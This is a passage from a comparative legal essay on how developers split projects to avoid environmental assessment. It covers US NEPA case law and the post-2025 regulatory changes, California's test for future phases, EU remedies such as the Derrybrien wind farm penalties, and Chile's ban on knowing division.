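The Service also said that the sales were too uncertain to assess. The court answered that sales certain enough to justify the road were also certain enough to analyse. English judges applied much the same logic to the bridge at Ashchurch, which had no purpose without future housing. An agency can still cite uncertainty about a later phase, unless it uses that phase to justify the first one. Three years after its earlier ruling, the American court ruled against the Forest Service again, over road reconstruction and timber sales in Montana, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Save the Yaak Comm. v. Block* (1988) records.

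The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies, went the other way in *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Stanley* (1987). Los Angeles had planned an 18.6-mile subway and completed a full impact statement on it. In 1984 the federal government cut its funding for local transit, so the city's transit authority asked for money for the first four miles. The federal transit agency assessed the shorter line, including the effects of ending it at Wilshire and Alvarado, and found no significant impact. Then a methane explosion on the longer route led Congress to bar federal money for any subway through the danger zone, so the transit authority had to look for another way to extend the line.

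A taxpayers' group argued that the agency had to consider the whole future system. The court applied four factors, asking whether the segment had logical end points, had substantial independent utility, left alternatives open, and avoided irretrievably committing federal money to related projects. The four-mile line satisfied all four. It would connect the main railway station with the business district and several bus and light rail routes, and cut travel time across the district by a quarter. The transit authority was considering four routes for the extension, all of which could start from this line.

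The court accepted that everyone had always seen the four miles as the start of something longer. As with the Grantham relief road, though, plans to build more did not by themselves make the parts one project.

The court's reasoning on money is less convincing. A California statute required construction in the San Fernando Valley within a year of the start of work, and the funding contract obliged the transit authority to plan an extension and pay for it. The court said that neither the statute nor the contract could force the federal agency to fund the extension without an environmental review. That is legally correct, but a city with four miles of tunnel has a strong practical reason to keep digging, and that kind of pressure decided the Idaho case. The result is still easy to defend, because the agency had reviewed those four miles as part of the original line. The taxpayers did not criticise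 that review but wanted an impact statement on an extension whose route nobody knew.

### Four upgrades of one gas pipeline

Neither of those cases involved cutting a project into similar pieces. The D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014) did. Between 2010 and 2013 the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company upgraded the eastern leg of a line that carries gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It laid a new 30-inch pipe beside the old 24-inch one. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate gas pipelines, received four applications:

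| Upgrade | New pipe |
| --- | --- |
| First | about 130 miles, with seven gaps |
| Second | 6.8 miles, filling one gap |
| Third | 40 miles, filling five gaps |
| Fourth | 7.9 miles, filling the last gap |

FERC reviewed the third upgrade alone and found no significant impact. At the time, the company was building the first, and FERC's reviews of the second and fourth overlapped with its review of the third. Environmental groups said that the third upgrade cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four together permanently cleared 628 acres.

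FERC argued that each upgrade had independent utility because the company had sold the extra capacity to customers under separate contracts. The court disagreed because all the gas enters at one end of the eastern leg and leaves at the other, so no customer uses only the third upgrade. FERC's own order also showed that the upgrades depended on each other financially. FERC wrote that the first upgrade made the third much cheaper, and the company had agreed with a customer to adjust the price of the first if it built a later upgrade that met certain conditions.

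The capacity figures support the same conclusion. The first upgrade added 350,000 dekatherms a day, or about 2,700 per mile of new pipe. The third added 636,000, or about 15,900 per mile. Some of the difference may come from new compressors, but the court explained that each extra length of wide pipe adds more capacity than the one before, as more of the line is widened. The third upgrade would have been a much worse investment without the first.

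FERC argued that a contract with a customer was enough to show independent utility. The court objected that a company could then apply for a pipeline a hundred yards at a time, with a contract for each piece. FERC also defended its project boundaries by saying that one end point was no more logical than another, but the court answered that this reasoning would allow sections one foot long.

The company said that when it began the first upgrade it did not know it would end up replacing the whole leg. The court replied, "That may be so", but still found the segmentation unlawful because of what FERC knew when it reviewed the third application. American and European law largely agree that parts of a project do not count as separate just because the developer did not initially plan to build them all.

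Timing was important to the decision. The court said that if the first upgrade had been in service for a decade before FERC considered the third, the two could have had independent utility. Judge Silberman joined the opinion because of this emphasis on timing. Judge Brown would not have decided the segmentation claim. Several of the upgrades were already finished, so she thought the claim could in practice only lead to a better analysis of cumulative impacts, which FERC had to provide anyway. FERC had dismissed those impacts in little more than a sentence.

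The D.C. Circuit relied on timing again in *City of Boston Delegation v. FERC* (2018), a dispute about three upgrades to another pipeline system in the north-east, but this time the challengers lost. FERC had approved the first upgrade before the company applied for the second, and the company never formally applied for the third. FERC never had more than one application pending at a time, so the court did not require it to review the upgrades together.

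It is reasonable not to make an agency review an application that doesn't exist. But under the two rulings, a pipeline company can avoid a joint review by waiting for one permit before applying for the next. The Austrian look-back period has the same weakness, though developers there have to wait five years. American courts have not set a number of years, so a company whose customers are willing to wait might need to delay only for months. Waiting still costs the company money if the earlier pieces need the later ones to be profitable.

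### Parts outside federal control

NEPA covers only federal actions, and the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Sierra Club v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2015) rested on that limit. The Sierra Club wanted a review of an entire oil pipeline, which ran nearly 600 miles from Illinois to Oklahoma, almost all of it across private land. Unlike an interstate gas pipeline, it needed no federal licence for the whole route, only approvals for certain stretches, such as river crossings and federal land. The court held that the rule on connected actions stops the government from dividing up its own actions, but does not require it to include private construction that it neither controls nor permits in its review.

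This was a single project by the ordinary test of usefulness, since an oil pipeline that stops at each river is of no use. But the result depended on who had power over the parts. That is partly reasonable, because an agency that can refuse only a river crossing has limited use for a study of farmland two counties away. But it leaves a large gap, because an oil company could build a longer pipeline with no federal review of most of it, while the gas company in the previous case had to accept a joint review of four upgrades.

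The gap is narrower where the federal part exists only to serve the private part. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Alpine Lakes Protection Soc'y v. U.S. Forest Serv* reports a case about a timber company that needed a Forest Service permit for an access road. The Service had put the permit in a category that normally needs no environmental review. A court held that the Service also had to consider the company's logging, because the road's sole purpose was to make the logging possible. That is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that only federal actions can be connected. The case differs in practice because refusing the road could have prevented the logging, so the agency had real influence over the private harm. The same is arguably true of a river crossing that a pipeline cannot avoid, and the D.C. Circuit's approach doesn't address that point well.

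### California's test for future phases

California has its own Environmental Quality Act, which applies to state and local agencies and to the private projects they approve. The state's courts take their main test for piecemealing from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Laurel Heights Improvement Association v. Regents of the University of California* (1988).

The university wanted to move biomedical research laboratories into a building in Laurel Heights, a neighbourhood of San Francisco. A state agency was still renting most of it, so at first the university could use only about 100,000 of the building's 354,000 square feet. The environmental report covered the laboratories in that space. The university expected to occupy the rest once the tenant left, but argued that it had not formally decided how to use it.

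The court found the report inadequate. A report must analyse a future expansion if it is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project and would probably change that project's scope, nature or environmental effects. The report need not analyse a foreseeable change that makes no difference to the effects, such as repainting the building, or a large expansion that is only a remote possibility.

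This test can reach phases that the independent-utility test misses. Laboratories in 100,000 square feet are useful even if the university never gets the other 254,000, so under the federal approach the university would have had a good argument for a separate review. In California, the report must cover a foreseeable second phase even if the first is useful on its own. A report on the first half of a quarry would likewise have to cover the second half if the operator had already told its investors about it.

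Like the English approach to uncertain later phases, the California test gives developers a reason to keep quiet about their later plans. The university ran into difficulty because its officials had said openly that they wanted the whole building. The independent-utility test is better in this respect, because a court can see that a bridge to an empty field has little use on its own, even if the developer has never mentioned houses.

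### Can almost any part be given some independent utility?

Critics of the independent-utility test usually complain that a competent lawyer can find a use for almost anything. Hapke argued that the test was subjective from the beginning, and that results could depend on which test a court chose. In the early cases, the main alternative was to consider whether a first step would irretrievably commit the government to later ones. Courts tended to discuss commitment when they wanted a broad review and usefulness when they wanted a narrow one.

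He gives the example of an old lock on the Mississippi that the Army Corps of Engineers planned to rebuild and enlarge. Ships could not fully use the larger lock until the Corps had enlarged the others on the river, so the first lock was a step towards rebuilding them all. But replacing a worn-out lock is also useful even if the others stay as they are. A court that asked about commitment, as the court in that case did, would want a statement on the whole network, while a court that asked about independent utility could accept a statement on the one lock.

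A 1983 New Jersey case about a development on wetlands is more troubling. According to Hapke, someone had intentionally split the project in two to avoid an impact statement, and the court still upheld a finding that the first half would have no significant impact. He blames the court for ignoring the 1978 regulation and applying older law. If he is right about the intent, the case shows that a test of usefulness does little to stop a developer from splitting a project into halves that are each worth building.

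The reply is that review needs a limit somewhere. In the coal litigation, the appeals court itself warned that an "infinite number" of links could be found between federal projects, and that the law surely did not require an infinite number of impact statements. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point in a 1987 case about widening Interstate 270 in Maryland, and quoted that case in its pipeline judgment. Each part of a road network helps traffic on many others. If that were enough reason to combine projects, "no project could be said to enjoy independent utility", and a county that wanted to widen a road would have to study the whole region.

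This shows that courts need some limit, but not that independent utility is the best one. How well the test works depends mostly on how much usefulness a court requires. A state might plan a four-lane, 40 km road between two cities and ask for money for the first 10 km, which ends at a village of 300 people. The villagers would use the road, so it has some utility. But under the Federal Highway Administration's version of the test, it must also be a reasonable expenditure even if nothing more is built, and four lanes to a small village probably aren't. The Ninth Circuit's definition, which depends on what an agency might reasonably build, leads to the same answer. Read this way, the test is fairly demanding for roads, bridges and pipelines, because an unfinished piece is usually a poor investment.

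The decision also depends on evidence that the agency or developer produces. In both the Idaho and the pipeline cases, the official documents showed that the stages were connected. An agency that has read those judgments could write a separate justification for each stage, for example by claiming some recreation and fire-fighting benefits for the logging road. A court can check such claims against the budget. If the benefits without the later stages come to a tenth of the cost, nobody was seriously considering the first stage alone. Pipeline companies would find it harder to justify each stage separately, because they must explain to FERC how each upgrade affects their prices.

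A stricter reading makes little difference where a developer cuts a project into similar pieces, such as the halves of a quarry. The rule on cumulative actions fit those cases better. It could cover two halves of a wetland development that did not depend on each other, as long as both were proposals and their combined effects were significant. Hapke suggested that agencies go further and plan by natural boundaries such as drainage basins, with one impact statement for each basin. That would limit the review without anyone having to decide where one project ends and another begins. It would suit the Forest Service, which manages whole basins, much better than an agency that sees only the permit applications private developers choose to send it.

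## What remains of the American rules since 2025?

The Council on Environmental Quality's definitions of connected, cumulative and similar actions no longer bind federal agencies, because the Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in April 2025. Seven weeks later, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about the scope of a review. The statute, the rulings based on it, and any rules that agencies have kept or written for themselves are still in force. An agency that divides its own project can still lose in court, but objectors have less text to rely on and a harder standard to meet.

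### The 2023 amendments

Congress amended NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which President Biden signed on 3 June 2023. Most of the amendments concern speed. An agency now normally has one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish a full impact statement (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025). The amendments also set page limits.

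Some of the changes affect project splitting. When several agencies are involved in a project, they must generally produce a single document, which makes it harder to split the review between them. But the Act now defines a major federal action as one under substantial federal control and responsibility, and it excludes private projects with little or no federal money. This helps developers who can confine federal involvement to a small part of a project.

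Congress copied several of the Council's rules into the statute, but not its definition of connected actions. The Council later withdrew its regulations, including that definition.

### Why the Council withdrew its regulations

NEPA created the Council as an adviser to the President. Its claim to bind other agencies depended on President Carter's 1977 executive order. In 2024 a panel of the D.C. Circuit declared that the Council had never had the power to issue binding regulations, although the parties had not argued the point. In *NEPA Without CEQ*, Behimer and Courchesne summarise the panel's reasoning, which they consider superficial, as being that the executive cannot make law through an executive order.

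President Trump revoked Carter's order on 20 January 2025. In February, the Council published a rule removing its regulations, and the rule took effect on 11 April. The Council received about 108,000 comments, some 90,000 of them form letters, and confirmed the removal without changes on 8 January 2026.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) responds to objectors who argued that Congress had accepted the Council's authority by referring to its regulations in dozens of other statutes. The Council answered that those statutes only borrowed definitions and procedures, and that Congress passed them while Carter's order was in force. The Council's history gives its position some support, since its chairman asked Congress in 1989 for explicit power to regulate, which he would hardly have needed if the Act clearly gave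 it.

The Council said that it was reconsidering only its power to issue its earlier rules, not their substance. It did not claim that the rule on connected actions misread NEPA, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that the statute allows segmentation. The Council also said that agencies must still comply with the Act and could look to the old regulations when defending reviews completed under them.

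### An 88-mile railway in Utah

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was about a proposed railway that would connect the Uinta Basin in Utah to the national network and let producers send waxy crude oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways, completed an impact statement in 2021 and authorised the line. The Board did not analyse the effects of extra drilling in the basin or of refining the oil elsewhere.

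Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups challenged the decision, and the D.C. Circuit agreed with them in 2023. Nobody disputed that the railway was meant to expand oil production, and the Board could refuse a line whose environmental harm outweighed its benefits. The court therefore concluded that the Board had to study the drilling and refining.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 29 May 2025. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records the vote as 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch taking no part. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that NEPA does not require an agency to consider the effects of upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review. In his view, a separate project breaks the chain of proximate causation, a causal link close enough to make it fair to hold someone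 responsible for a result. The agency still has to consider distant effects of the project itself, which may include harm to fish many miles downstream caused by run-off from a railway.

The other three justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. Justice Sotomayor would first have asked whether the Board had the power to act on the harm. The Board lacked that power because it could not reject the railway over what the trains would carry.

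The majority also said that judges should accept an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness", including which effects to study and in how much detail. Kranz and Perls note that courts decide for themselves whether an agency has authority over another project, because that is a legal question, but defer to the agency on whether two projects are separate in time and place, because that is a factual one.

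Segmentation claims are now harder to win because courts defer to the agency accused of dividing a project on whether it was a single project in the first place.

### The exception for interrelated projects

The Court left an exception for other projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place" to the one under review, such as housing built next to a ski resort at the same time. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) both read the exception as applying where the works amount to a single project within the agency's authority. An analysis on JD Supra notes that the ski-resort example resembles older disputes about connected actions, and advises agencies and developers to keep watching for segmentation claims.

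Under this exception, the Idaho logging road would probably still need a joint review with the timber sales. The Forest Service controlled both the road and the sales, which were in the same forest, and it approved the first sale nine months after the road. The four gas pipeline upgrades also look like one project, since FERC licensed all of them, they were on the same line, and they overlapped in time.

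In the case of the timber company's access road, however, a court made the Forest Service consider private logging because the road had no other purpose. The D.C. Circuit reasoned in much the same way about the Utah railway, and the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. A shared purpose no longer seems to be enough to make an agency consider another activity that it does not regulate.

Deference to the agency could change the outcome of a close case even where the agency controls every part of the project. It would matter less in cases like the logging road and the pipeline, where the agencies linked the stages in their own documents. A judge who defers to an agency can still find that it acted unreasonably by ignoring its own cost-benefit analysis.

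### What the agencies wrote instead

By January 2026 more than a dozen departments and agencies had published new or revised procedures. The most detailed comparison with the old rules concerns the Department of the Interior, which manages large areas of federal land. In its comments on the department's July 2025 handbook, the environmental law group Earthjustice (2025) set the new definition of connected actions beside the Council's last version, from 2024:

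| Point | Council's 2024 rule | Interior's July 2025 handbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One action triggers another | The second "may require NEPA review" | The second must "independently" require further environmental documents |
| One action needs another | It "cannot or will not proceed" without the other | It cannot proceed without the other |
| Parts of a larger action | They depend on the larger action for their justification | Different wording, apparently with the same meaning |
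| Whose actions count | "closely related Federal activities or decisions" | Federal actions only |
| Avoiding a finding of significance by segmenting an action | Prohibited | No equivalent provision |

The loss of "will not" could matter because the Forest Service would never have built the Idaho road without selling timber, though it physically could have. Read literally, the second row of the handbook's definition therefore does not cover the road. The third row still would, because only the timber justified the road. An objector would lose one of two arguments, probably the one that is easier to prove.

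Earthjustice also complains that the handbook covers only federal actions. This objection is weaker, since the Council's 2024 definition was also about federal activities, and the D.C. Circuit had already excluded private construction in the 2015 oil pipeline case. The handbook's omission of the ban on segmenting is a more serious change. The ban applied when an agency was deciding whether effects were significant, which is when dividing a project can make its effects seem insignificant.

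Interior finalised its procedures in February 2026. WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the department's view that its concept of connected actions largely follows the 1978 text, while clarifying that the review covers the federal action and not independent private activity. If the department applies it that way, the changes in wording may make little difference. But a handbook is guidance, which Interior can rewrite more quickly than a regulation and a court is less likely to enforce.

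The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) also let its bureaus apply several categorical exclusions to one action made up of smaller ones. For example, if a scheme consists of a track, a fence and some tree clearance, and each fits a different exclusion, the bureau can exempt the whole scheme without an environmental assessment, even though no single exclusion covers it. Certain "extraordinary circumstances", such as highly uncertain and potentially significant effects, still rule this out. Otherwise, a bureau can openly divide an action into exempt elements, which comes close to what the old ban on segmenting was meant to stop.

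Interior's handbook also changes how its bureaus handle phased work. If a project changes while part of it is unfinished, the bureau may have to supplement its impact statement. The July 2025 version gives the bureau discretion to decide whether new circumstances or information are substantial enough to require a supplement. Earthjustice argues that the statute allows no such discretion, because the Supreme Court has treated the decision to supplement a statement much like the decision to prepare one.

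Other agencies took different approaches:

- **Highways.** The Federal Highway Administration had its three requirements for a stretch of road in its own regulations. Kranz and Perls cited them in June 2025 as an explicit prohibition on segmentation that did not depend on the Council. The Administration revised its NEPA regulations the following month, so anyone relying on the prohibition needs to check the current text.
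- **Energy.** The Department of Energy (2025) moved most of its procedures out of its regulations, keeping mainly its lists of exempt actions and a provision for emergencies.
- **Defense.** The Department of Defense (2025) issued one set of procedures that also covers the civil works of the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, locks and flood defences.
- **Gas pipelines.** FERC deleted references to the Council's regulations from its own rules and published a staff manual.

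A developer whose project needs permits from two of these agencies may now find that they define the end of the project differently. The single-document requirement from 2023 should limit this problem, since the agencies have to agree on one text.

Objectors may also find a split harder to notice. An Interior bureau must issue a notice when it intends to prepare an impact statement, but it need not otherwise ask for public comment or circulate a draft, though it may. In Europe, residents and environmental groups often discovered that applications were connected, which was possible because the authority had published them.

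### Does the older case law survive?

Behimer and Courchesne list the statute, case law and binding agency regulations as the remaining authority. The case law gives only partial guidance, because some of it interpreted a regulation that no longer exists.

The rule from the Supreme Court's 1976 coal decision is the most secure. The decision came two years before the Council's regulation and rested on the word "proposal" in the Act, so the duty to consider related pending proposals together comes from the statute. The first independent-utility rulings on highways are also older than the regulation.

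The logging-road and pipeline rulings are more vulnerable, since both courts relied on the deleted definition of connected actions. But the Council based its 1978 regulation partly on how judges had already interpreted the Act, so that interpretation arguably survives the deletion. This argument is good for parts that depend on each other, because an agency that assesses half of an indivisible project has not described the effects of what it is really proposing. It is weaker for similar actions, where the regulation left agencies the most discretion.

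Courts have so far applied *Seven County* most clearly to emissions. *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld FERC's approval of the Cumberland gas pipeline. The court held that *Seven County* had displaced the circuit's 2017 precedent, which required FERC to analyse the emissions from burning the gas a pipeline would carry. Paterson cites an August ruling to the same effect. A power station that burns gas is a separate project under almost any test, so the September decision does not settle when an agency has wrongly divided the pipeline itself. On its own, the decision leaves the 2014 ruling on the four upgrades intact.

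### Has cumulative review lost its legal basis?

Paterson argues that cumulative assessment has become optional. Agencies used to ask whether an effect was reasonably foreseeable, but now they can ask whether they regulate the activity that causes it. He calls the result "jurisdictional segmentation" because an agency can avoid studying a whole project by stopping at the limit of its own powers, without having to split the project into pieces. He thinks this conflicts with the opening policy of the National Environmental Policy Act, which includes preventing environmental damage and fulfilling duties to later generations.

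Kranz and Perls add a practical objection. The Supreme Court assumed that other agencies would examine the drilling and refining in their own reviews. If Congress and the agencies exempt more projects, the drilling and refining may not be reviewed at all. Most federal pollution laws won't make up for the missing reviews, because they regulate one source or one pollutant at a time.

Defenders reply that the statute never required agencies to study other people's projects. It requires a statement on the effects of the proposed action and does not use the term "cumulative effects", as the Council pointed out in its February 2025 guidance. The Cato Institute article *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* blames lower courts for turning a procedural duty into an obstacle that often killed projects. It notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge.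 Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* regards the judgment as mostly affirming earlier limits.

Both positions go too far if taken literally. The 1976 coal ruling contradicts the claim that agencies never had to look beyond one project, at least for proposals pending before the same agency, and it still gives cumulative review some legal basis. The broader duty imposed by the Council, to include past, present and foreseeable future actions by anyone, is gone. That duty had already lapsed once, between 2020 and 2022, under rules from the first Trump administration.

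Interior says that its bureaus should still study the incremental change an action causes, and that this was all the 1978 regulation required. Because an increment is hard to judge without knowing what is already there, a bureau that follows this approach would have to describe existing projects as background. It would have more freedom to ignore future projects, and that omission would help a developer planning to build in stages the most.

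State law is unaffected, so California's test for future phases still applies there.

### Paying for a faster review

Congress has continued to change the statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that let a developer pay the government to prepare its environmental document and barred courts from reviewing that document. Kranz and Perls report that a Senate committee proposed a similar provision, then dropped the protection from judicial review.

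Section 112 of NEPA now lets developers pay a fee for faster environmental review. According to WilmerHale, a developer that pays gets an environmental assessment within 180 days, or a full impact statement within a year of the agency's formal notice. Those limits are about half the usual ones.

The immunity in the House version would have seriously hindered segmentation claims, because an agency could have assessed one stage of a project, found no significant impact, and faced no challenge over the stages it left out. Faster review without immunity may reduce splitting a little, because a company that can get a full statement within a year saves less time by dividing its project. But it could also encourage the agency to define the project narrowly, since that makes the deadline easier to meet.

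## What happens when splitting is found after the work has begun?

By the time a court rules that a project needed an assessment, the developer has often built much of it. Madrid's ring road was almost complete when the CJEU ruled. An assessment at that stage can no longer influence where the road goes, so the remedy has to deal with works already built. The remedy also affects the next developer, who will weigh the burden of asking for an assessment now against the consequences of being caught without one later.

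### The European duty to put things right

Under EU law, a developer may not start work on a project that needs an assessment until the assessment is done and the permit granted. If an authority grants the permit without an assessment, the member state must "nullify the unlawful consequences" of that breach. According to the European Commission's guide to the case law, every authority must do what it can within its powers, for example by revoking or suspending the permit while the assessment is carried out. This duty applies whenever a required assessment is missing, whether because the project was split, a threshold was unlawful or an official made a mistake.

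A developer can't fully escape this duty by waiting. In a case about the Austrian town of Wiener Neustadt, the CJEU accepted that a state may give objectors only three years to challenge a permit. But the state may not treat the project as lawfully authorised after that, as far as the assessment is concerned. Neighbours may then have to rely on the authority that granted the permit to reopen it, which it will rarely want to do.

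Neighbours are also unlikely to win compensation. An Austrian homeowner, Ms Leth, sought damages because noise had reduced the value of her house. The CJEU said that the Directive is meant to prevent this kind of loss, but that skipping an assessment does not normally cause it, because an assessment would not have prohibited the noisy project. National courts can still find a direct causal link on the facts. Even then, the state is the defendant, so the claim does little to deter a private developer.

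### Two biogas plants in Italy

In *Comune di Corridonia and Others v Provincia di Macerata* (2017), a case about two biogas plants in the Marche region, the Court of Justice of the European Union set the conditions for assessing a project after work has begun. In October 2011 one of the companies asked the province to screen its plant. A month later a new regional law exempted plants below a certain heating capacity, so the province closed the procedure and the region granted a permit. The municipality of Corridonia sued, and in 2013 a court annulled the permit. The province then assessed the plants, which were already built, and found that they met environmental standards. Municipalities and residents argued that the assessment came too late.

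The Court held that a state may allow a late assessment on two conditions. The national rules must not give developers an opportunity to circumvent EU law, and the assessment must cover the plant's effects since its completion as well as its future effects. The Court also said that late assessment must remain the exception.

The second condition stops an operator from treating past damage as part of the baseline. If a quarry has already drained a neighbour's well, the report has to include that damage. But a late assessment can't restore the choice between sites, and informing that choice is a large part of what an early assessment is for.

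Three facts helped the Italian companies. They had tried to get an assessment, the authorities had refused because of a law that only later turned out to be incompatible with the Directive, and the plants had stopped operating. A company that had split its project to avoid an assessment could not claim to have tried to get one, and usually could not claim that the authorities had refused one because of such a law. A developer's conduct may therefore affect whether a state can lawfully regularise a project afterwards, even though its motives do not affect whether the project needs an assessment.

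Italian law also provided for tougher measures when a developer had built without the required screening or assessment. The authorities had to suspend the works and could order the person responsible to demolish them and restore the site at their own expense.

### The wind farm at Derrybrien

The Derrybrien wind farm in County Galway shows how slowly the European remedy can work. A subsidiary of Ireland's state-controlled Electricity Supply Board (ESB) built the farm's 70 turbines under permits granted in three phases. Construction dislodged about half a million cubic metres of peat from a mountainside, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Trees and debris flowed downhill for days.

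| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2003 | The peat slide |
| 3 July 2008 | The CJEU finds that Ireland permitted the wind farm without a proper assessment |
| 12 November 2019 | The CJEU imposes financial penalties because there is still no assessment |
| August 2020 | The operator applies for retrospective consent |
| 4 February 2022 | The planning board refuses it |
| 16 March 2022 | ESB decides to close the wind farm permanently |
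| 1 February 2023 | The European Commission confirms that Ireland has complied |

Ireland breached the Directive by failing to carry out an assessment, not by dividing the project into phases, but the 2008 judgment is relevant to splitting by component. The version of the Directive that applied to the first two phases did not list wind farms, but it did list peat extraction and road building, and the project needed both. The CJEU held that these works could have significant effects even if they were secondary to the wind farm, so the authorities should have assessed them.

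In the same judgment, the Court rejected Ireland's general system for legalising unauthorised building. A developer could apply for "retention permission" after finishing the work, without showing any exceptional circumstances, and it had the same effect as ordinary permission. The Court thought this could encourage developers not to check whether they needed an assessment. That concern is fair, because a developer has little reason to ask first if permission is just as easy to get afterwards.

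Ireland replaced this with a procedure called substitute consent, but by the time of the second judgment in 2019 the operator of Derrybrien had not applied for it and the authorities had not started the procedure themselves. Ireland told the Court that national law limited who could start it, and that the permits were final and the operator was entitled to rely on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties for failing to comply* (2019), a press release on the second judgment, explains why these arguments failed. A state can't rely on its own procedural limits to avoid a duty under EU law, and the Directive also bound the operator because Ireland controlled it.

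### Who paid for Derrybrien

In *European Commission v Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Ireland to pay a lump sum of €5 million, plus €15,000 for each day until it complied. The Commission had asked for €12,264 a day and a lump sum of €1,343.20 for each day since the 2008 judgment, or about €5.6 million in total. The Court set the lump sum slightly below the Commission's figure and the daily penalty, which puts pressure on a state to act, about a fifth above it.

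The daily penalty ran for 815 days and came to €12.2 million, bringing the total to about €17.2 million. The responsible minister said in an answer published by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2022) that his department had made all the payments up to then. Roughly two thirds of the daily penalties accrued while the planning board was assessing the operator's application for the wind farm.

The operator paid none of these fines, but it lost the wind farm. According to the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*, the refusal made the site an unauthorised development under Irish law, and ESB was preparing to decommission it. Because the state controls ESB, the public bore much of the loss of the wind farm as well as much of the fines.

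If the developer were private, the two losses would fall on different people. Taxpayers would pay the fines, while the developer would keep earning money from the project until an authority stopped it. The developer might also recover some of its losses, because an operator that followed national legislation later found to breach EU law can claim compensation from the state under national rules. Compensation seems fair for the Italian biogas companies, but it would be much less fair for a company that had pressed for a high threshold and then sized its projects to fit under it.

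Penalties on the state mainly affect the state, by giving its government a reason to fix its legislation and reopen old permits. They also come late, because the Court can normally impose them only after the Commission has won one case and brought a second. In Ireland's case, they came more than eleven years after the first judgment.

### When a late assessment deters nobody

Suppose an assessment costs a developer €1 million, including the cost of the delay. If the developer splits the project, it has a 10% chance of being caught, and the only consequence is that it must then do the assessment. Its expected cost is €100,000. Splitting would be cheaper even with a 90% chance of being caught, because a developer that is caught pays no more than it would have paid at the start. It would probably pay less, since a late assessment causes no delay if the plant can keep running.

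A remedy deters splitting only if it adds a further loss to the cost of the assessment, such as a fine, a suspension or the demolition of finished works. If *p* is the chance that the remedy applies, *A* the cost of an assessment and *L* the further loss, splitting stops saving money on average when *p*(*A* + *L*) is at least *A*. *L* must therefore be at least *A*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is nine times the cost of the assessment when *p* is 10%.

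Refusal can impose such a loss. An honest developer whose application fails loses its planning costs, but a developer in ESB's position also loses its turbines. This risk deters only developers who believe that an authority would close a working plant. Developers may reasonably doubt that, since closure also harms employees, customers and, in this case, the supply of renewable electricity. Derrybrien is evidence that closure can happen, although it came after years of pressure from the Commission.

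### Chile's rule against knowing division

Article 11 bis of Chile's general environmental law, Law 19.300, expressly prohibits splitting. A developer may not knowingly divide a project to avoid the assessment system or to change the type of assessment. Chile has two types, a full study for projects with significant effects and a simpler declaration for others. A company can therefore break the rule by submitting two declarations for what should have been one study, even though both halves went through the system.

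Chile's environmental regulator, the Superintendencia del Medio Ambiente, decides whether a developer has broken the ban on project splitting, and can order the developer to submit the whole project for assessment. The ban does not apply if the developer shows that the project will be carried out in phases.

This exemption could fix a weakness of the English and Californian tests, which give developers a reason not to disclose later phases. In Chile, a developer that discloses its phases at the start has a defence against later accusations of splitting. But the exemption should cover only phases disclosed at the start. Nearly every split project is built in phases, so if developers could wait to disclose them until the regulator investigated, nearly any developer that split a project could use the exemption.

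### Intent or effects?

Chile's rule depends on what the developer knew and intended, whereas the EU's depends on effects. Suppose the threshold is 100 units, and an operator builds 60 and applies two years later to build 60 more on the next plot. If a budget from before the first application shows a plan for 120 units, the operator has probably broken Chile's rule. If it decided to expand only because the first 60 sold well, it has not. An EU authority would reach the same answer in both cases, because it would look at the two plots, the equipment they share and their combined effects.

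An authority can prove most of what the EU rule requires from maps and application forms. Proving intent usually requires a document that the developer controls. Some developers carelessly reveal their plans, like the one on Gozo that advertised four separate applications as a single complex, but a well-advised company will not write down that it chose 24.75 MW to stay under 25. Regulators can infer intent from timing, common ownership and sizes just below a threshold, but they would use much the same evidence under an effects-based rule, where they would have less to prove. A rebuttable presumption like the one Pouikli and Tsakalogianni proposed would help.

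The need to prove intent also weakens deterrence. This table uses the calculation above and assumes that a regulator can prove intent in half of the splits it discovers:

| Chance of discovery | Further loss needed, effects-based rule | Further loss needed, intent-based rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 times the cost of an assessment | 19 times |
| 25% | 3 times | 7 times |
| 50% | Equal to the cost | 3 times |

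An intent-based rule may make up for some of this because legislators and judges are more willing to impose heavy penalties on people who cheated. A fine of nineteen times the cost of an assessment is hard to justify for a farmer who misjudged demand.

That is also the best fairness argument for requiring intent. An effects-based rule can impose an assessment on a developer that did nothing wrong, as it did on the Salzburg airport company. But an assessment is a duty to provide information, and the developer would have had that duty from the start if it had applied for everything together, so the burden seems tolerable. Demolition or a large fine would be harder to justify. People downstream get the same polluted water whether the operator split the project deliberately or expanded because its business did well, and a rule that covers only deliberate splitting doesn't protect them in the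 second case.

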